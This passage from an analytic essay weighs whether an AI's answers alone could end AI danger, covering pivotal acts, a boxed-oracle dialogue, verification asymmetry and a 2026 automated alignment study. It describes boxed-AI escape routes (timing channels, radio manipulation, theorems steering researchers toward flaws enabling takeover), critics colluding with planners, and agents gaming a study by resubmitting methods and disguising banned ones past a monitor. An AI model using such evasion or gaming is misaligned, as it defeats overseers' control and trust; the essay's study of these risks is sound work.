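| Ordinary work, such as driving and bookkeeping | A great deal, most of it routine | Delay in unusual cases |
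| Defence against very fast attacks | Responses within seconds | Possibly most of the value |
| Changes that some people oppose | Winning or getting round their consent | Whatever could be gained without their consent |

The first three rows probably cover most of what Karnofsky, Amodei, and Erdil and Barnett hope for. These writers disagree about how much of the value comes from research and how much from ordinary work, but neither source depends on methods that would surprise people.

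The fourth row is different because waiting for approval can defeat the purpose. Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over fast decisions, as in missile defence and financial trading. But he adds that people can approve quick responses in advance, just as a nuclear strategy takes years to write but allows an immediate strike. A company could similarly let its software disconnect any computer that suddenly starts copying files. Advance approval works less well against an intelligent attacker, who will look for a method the defenders have not planned for. If the attack takes five minutes and approving a new response takes ten, the response will come too late.

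In the last row, more time would not help, because people have considered the action and refused it. Their refusal can be a mistake. Amodei thinks that regulators should arguably have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months, and if so, people died because of the other seven months of delay. An AI system could have presented evidence for a faster decision, which is a kind of answer. A system that bypassed the regulators would have saved time in that case, but it would also bypass them when they were right to wait. The problem is most severe for any single act meant to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, since some of those people would certainly refuse.

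## Whether an answer alone could be pivotal

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky defines a *pivotal act* as a single very large act that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world. A cure for most cancers would be enormously valuable, but it wouldn't qualify, because every AI developer could still build whatever they could build before. Yudkowsky expects that about two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five more will be able to do so. A careful leader who builds only weak, harmless systems doesn't solve this problem, because those systems can't stop the other developers.

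His usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which developers train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take. Any such act has to work within a year or two, and on people who never agreed to it.

An answer changes nothing until somebody uses it, so an answer alone could be pivotal only if people could do the remaining work themselves.

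### A machine that outputs one bit

A dialogue about a "Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle", named after the standard axioms of set theory, explores how little an AI can output and still be useful. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm.

| Alice's proposal | What Bob thinks could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | A mistake in its goals leads it to do something else |
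| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link | It uses the currents in its circuits to alter the radio waves |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It manipulates the people who read its answers |
| Nobody tells it about people | It deduces a great deal from its own code |
| It answers in a few bits | It sends information by varying how long it takes |
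| People control the timing and ask only which of two policies is better | It picks the policy that helps a future hostile AI |
| It proves theorems that people chose, and a checker outputs 1 or 0 and is then destroyed | Bob agrees that this might work |

Bob has accepted the last design but calls it useless. He says it could report that the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms, but that wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Alice replies that it could advance mathematics further than people would in 200 years. Bob, who speaks for MIRI's researchers, thinks it would have advanced their own field by a week or a month, because most of their work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them.

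Bob is comparing designs by a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{danger ends}) = P(\text{system works safely}) \times P(\text{its output is enough} \mid \text{it works safely})$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has a 10% chance of working safely and, if it does, an 80% chance of ending the danger. The one-bit machine has a 99% chance of working safely but then only a 0.1% chance of ending the danger. Overall, the agent has an 8% chance of safely ending the danger and the machine has about a 0.1% chance, so the safer design is far less likely to succeed.

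This comparison leaves out what happens if no pivotal act takes place. Suppose that either system kills everyone if it goes wrong, and that rivals will do the same with probability $r$ if nobody stops them. With the figures above, building the agent gives people a better chance of survival only if $r$ is above about 92%. Bob's reasoning is therefore sound for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, but someone who puts $r$ at one half should prefer the one-bit machine, or no machine at all.

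People could rely on the single bit if it were a 1, as on any checked proof, but a 0 would mean only that the system had supplied no valid proof, and a hostile system could have withheld one.

Alice finally suggests letting the system propose theorems as well as prove them. This would make it useful to researchers like Bob, but would also undo most of the restriction. A statement of 1,000 characters, drawn from 64 symbols, can carry 6,000 bits. The checker would confirm that each theorem was true, but wouldn't show why the system had chosen it over other true ones. Bob fears that the system could choose a theorem about AI design for its effect on researchers, drawing them towards a framework with a hidden flaw that a later system could use to take over.

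### Looking for a theorem that would save the world

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a forum post, quotes Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo, in which he said that if there were a pivotal act that consisted entirely of outputting a machine-readable proof, "I would pivot there!" His example was a world in which aliens hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He thought a fairly shallow system might find such a proof by combining a vast memory of proof patterns with a very deep search, without the general reasoning that people use both to prove theorems and to manipulate one another. He added that he didn't know how to build even this system without killing everybody.

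AI systems have since proved some very hard theorems, though with thousands of cooperating agents rather than the shallow search Yudkowsky imagined. None of those theorems limits what another developer can build. The gap in his example has always been that nobody is offering safety in return for a proof.

The post tries to fill that gap with a plan in three stages:

1. Use a "Math AI", which answers formally stated questions with machine-readable proofs, to earn \$100 billion or more. The post suggests finance, materials science and nuclear energy as places where the right theorem could be worth a lot of money.
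2. Spend the money on an international intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI research. The post puts the annual budget of America's National Security Agency at \$10 billion, so \$100 billion would pay for an agency of that size for ten years. The Math AI would help by breaking codes and finding unknown software flaws.
3. Persuade developers to stop, and build support for an international ban. Cloud companies under close supervision might become the only buyers of the most powerful hardware.

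The post's author had called an earlier version "a stupid plan" to encourage people to improve it, and admits having thought least about the last stage. That stage is the only one that would stop anyone, and people would do nearly all the work in it, including recruiting analysts, negotiating with governments, inspecting data centres and deciding what to do about a country that refused. In the first stage, people would have to turn theorems into products and sell them. The Math AI's direct contribution would be money and some espionage.

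One commenter pointed out that this was two plans, one for making money and another for spending it. The author agreed and accepted that the money was more likely to come from a very rich backer, who could start at once without waiting for a Math AI. If so, something other than a lack of proofs is holding the plan back.

Yudkowsky's list contains a general argument that plans like this must fail. He claims there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning things an AI could do that are powerful enough to stop every other dangerous project but weak enough to be safe. He argues that people can't currently carry out such an act by themselves because rivals of roughly equal ability oppose them. They would need a system that works out things they are nowhere near working out, and he thinks weakness alone would not make such a system safe.

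The fact that people haven't done something doesn't show that they couldn't work out how, which is a weakness in the argument. Governments often know how to do something but lack the money, the evidence or an agreement. Suppose an AI designed a cheap seal that showed whether anyone had used a computer chip for forbidden training. If engineers spent a year trying to defeat the seal and failed, governments that had refused a treaty they couldn't enforce might sign one. The pivotal act would be the treaty, not the design, but a weak system might be able to supply the design that made the treaty enforceable.

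Yudkowsky would probably reply with another claim from the list, that if an output is powerful enough to save the world, people can't check it before they use it. He argues that people could foresee every effect of an AI's plan only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field. He compares such a plan to the design of an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold.

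### When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but anyone given them can confirm them in a split second. On a smaller scale, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, while checking that $83 \times 97 = 8{,}051$ takes one multiplication. The two factors are a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that makes a claim quick to verify.

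Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds sudoku, crosswords and a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write, though anyone can quickly see that it works. The website is a weaker example because a visitor can see that the pages load, but not whether the site is leaking passwords.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that judging research is usually easier than producing it. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. If this holds for research on AI alignment, people could hand much of the work to AI systems and keep only the results that pass inspection.

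In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth calls this the main difference between them, and thinks Christiano is almost certainly wrong. He expects that if he researched nearly any object in his house, he would find it worse than it needed to be in some way he hadn't noticed. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. His other examples include:

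- Choosing the best fridge for his own long-term values. He couldn't check even a mathematical proof that he had found it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions are right.
- Making one part of a product that needs 100 people to do their jobs correctly. If it fails, he may never learn whether his part was to blame.
- Buying code from a contractor. Stating formally what the code should do can take as much work as writing it.

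Several commenters thought he had answered the wrong claim. They argued that checking can be hard and still be easier than producing, and that a hidden fault in a fridge matters little to a buyer who couldn't have built a better one. One added that Christiano doesn't think checking is easy in general, and considers it hard to tell whether a job applicant will be any good. This correction seems fair for ordinary purchases, where being better off on average is enough. It helps less with a pivotal plan, because people might use the plan only once and one missed flaw could be fatal.

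The difficulty depends partly on the form of the claim. Let $B(y, x)$ mean that plan $y$ goes badly wrong in situation $x$. Then

$$\text{flawed: } \exists x\, B(y,x) \qquad\qquad \text{safe: } \forall x\, \neg B(y,x)$$

The first formula means that some situation breaks the plan, and the second means that none does. A critic can often prove that the plan is flawed by pointing to one bad situation, which serves as a certificate. There is usually no such certificate for safety, because a plan is safe only if no situation breaks it.

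Defenders of Christiano's view therefore want AI systems to look for flaws and people to judge only the flaws those systems report. Entries in a contest for writing innocent-looking but malicious code give this some support, since even laypeople can apparently recognise the trick soon after somebody points it out. The objection is that fixing every reported flaw doesn't show that none remain. A critic may report nothing because the plan is good, because it is too weak to find the flaws, or because it has chosen not to reveal them.

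Christiano has suggested training the critic and the planner in the same network and on the same data, so that the critic can draw on whatever the planner knows. Yudkowsky doubts that people could rely on a very capable critic in any case. He thinks it could make a deal with the planner to let a harmful design through in return for a share of the planner's gains.

These arguments matter more for some answers than for others.

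| Answer | What people can check before using it | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| The factors of a large number | The whole claim | Nothing |
| A program | Whether it passes tests | Whether it fails on inputs nobody tried |
| A way to train more honest AI | How the trained model behaves in tests | How it behaves when a lie could do great harm |
| A 20-year plan for an international ban on dangerous AI | Whether the budget adds up and each step is legal | How governments that don't exist yet will respond |

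The long-term policy plan is the hardest to evaluate. Most of the evidence about whether it works would arrive after people had committed to it, when they couldn't go back and try a different plan. A critic could raise many objections, such as that some country would withdraw in year 12, but people might be no better at judging the objections than at judging the plan. Wentworth's argument about searching for plans also applies here, because a search for the plan most likely to bring about a ban would tend to favor methods that people would reject.

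### Alignment research as the pivotal answer

Alignment research falls between factoring and policy and is the most natural candidate for a pivotal answer. A reliable method for making powerful AI safe would greatly raise the first probability in Bob's product. People could then build an agent for the pivotal act with much less risk, or every developer could adopt the method.

Anthropic has begun to test how much of this research AI can do. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented a first experiment in April. Agents studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic found that they outperformed human researchers. A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, sycophancy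 (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, in a repeated cycle:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then chose a training method and described it in a short paper.
2. A monitor read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
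3. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program tested the model and posted its score.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.85 would have closed $0.45/0.60 = 75\%$ of the gap. The researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which lowers the combined score when results are uneven. Scores of 90%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of about 42%.

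The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost all cases they reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people attempted. For deception, Anthropic's chart shows the agents' best methods at 85%, but only the average human result, 20%. According to the accompanying text, Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal somewhere between 60% and 70%.

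Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of about 150 methods also makes the agents look better than they are. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high.

The people's more important disadvantage was that they couldn't test their ideas. Each was in effect an answer-only system, allowed a single proposal. The agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. At a steady pace over 48 hours, they would have tried about 20 methods by then. Starting them with a human idea didn't change how well they did. This suggests that the agents' advantage came more from running experiments than from having better ideas, though the study didn't test agents limited to a single proposal.

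Most of their ideas weren't new either. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is a published technique. In two further runs, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. In the Petri audit, the winning method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

The experiments required agents only to run training code and submit the result. People could have run the code themselves, though they would have had to handle about 150 programs for each problem. The agents still found some means that their instructions ruled out. A second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of the tests in their training data, or described a banned method in a way meant to get it past the reviewer.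 No cheating attempt became a reported result, but the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

A further experiment came closer to what a pivotal answer would require, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, Petri supplied both the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise and the final result, whereas in the main study it was a separate test.

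### What the benchmarks leave out

Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had tests, which makes the answers relatively easy to check. The first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), stated that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version is more careful, referring to benchmarks and evaluations chosen in advance and dropping "reliably" from the title. Someone still has to judge whether a low deception score on these tests means that a much more capable model will be honest.

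Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this judgement is where automated research could go disastrously wrong, even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They separate "crisp" tasks, which have clear standards of success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts can disagree. Deciding whether the next AI system is safe to release is a fuzzy task, and people can't test whether it is safe by releasing it and waiting for a catastrophe. If developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

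Results that are each correct can still be combined incorrectly. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a new model is safe, and ten studies each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the odds become $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ to 1. If all ten rely on the same assumption and effectively repeat one observation, the odds are only 2 to 1. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and a reader could check every study without finding an error in any of them.

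Such tests can miss serious misalignment. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, but these don't help with problems that nobody has thought to test for.

### Many modest contributions instead of one act

Christiano's approach relies on many contributions rather than a single answer that ends the danger. AI systems would help people supervise slightly stronger systems, which would then help them supervise the next generation. Better tests would give developers and governments clearer reasons to slow down. Each contribution could be small enough to check, and later work could correct many of the mistakes. In the dialogue, Bob dismisses this kind of progress as adding one more thing to a big pool, which is a fair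 description, but many such additions could together be enough.

Suppose each of six developers has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$. Researchers then publish a collection of methods that reduces each developer's risk to 1%. If all six use the methods, that chance falls to about 6%. If one refuses, it falls to about 14%, and most of the remaining risk comes from that developer. No single paper in the collection would be pivotal, and nobody would have had to stop anyone by force.

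The same calculation shows why Yudkowsky is unimpressed. If a developer who ignores the methods is 99% likely to cause a catastrophe, one such developer keeps the total risk above 99%, however careful the other five are. Modest contributions can replace a pivotal act if careless developers are only moderately dangerous, or if the methods take so little effort and are so useful that even careless developers adopt them. Chen and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging about the effort required, since their methods needed half an hour of training on one processor and largely preserved the abilities they measured. They have published their code but can't make other developers use it.
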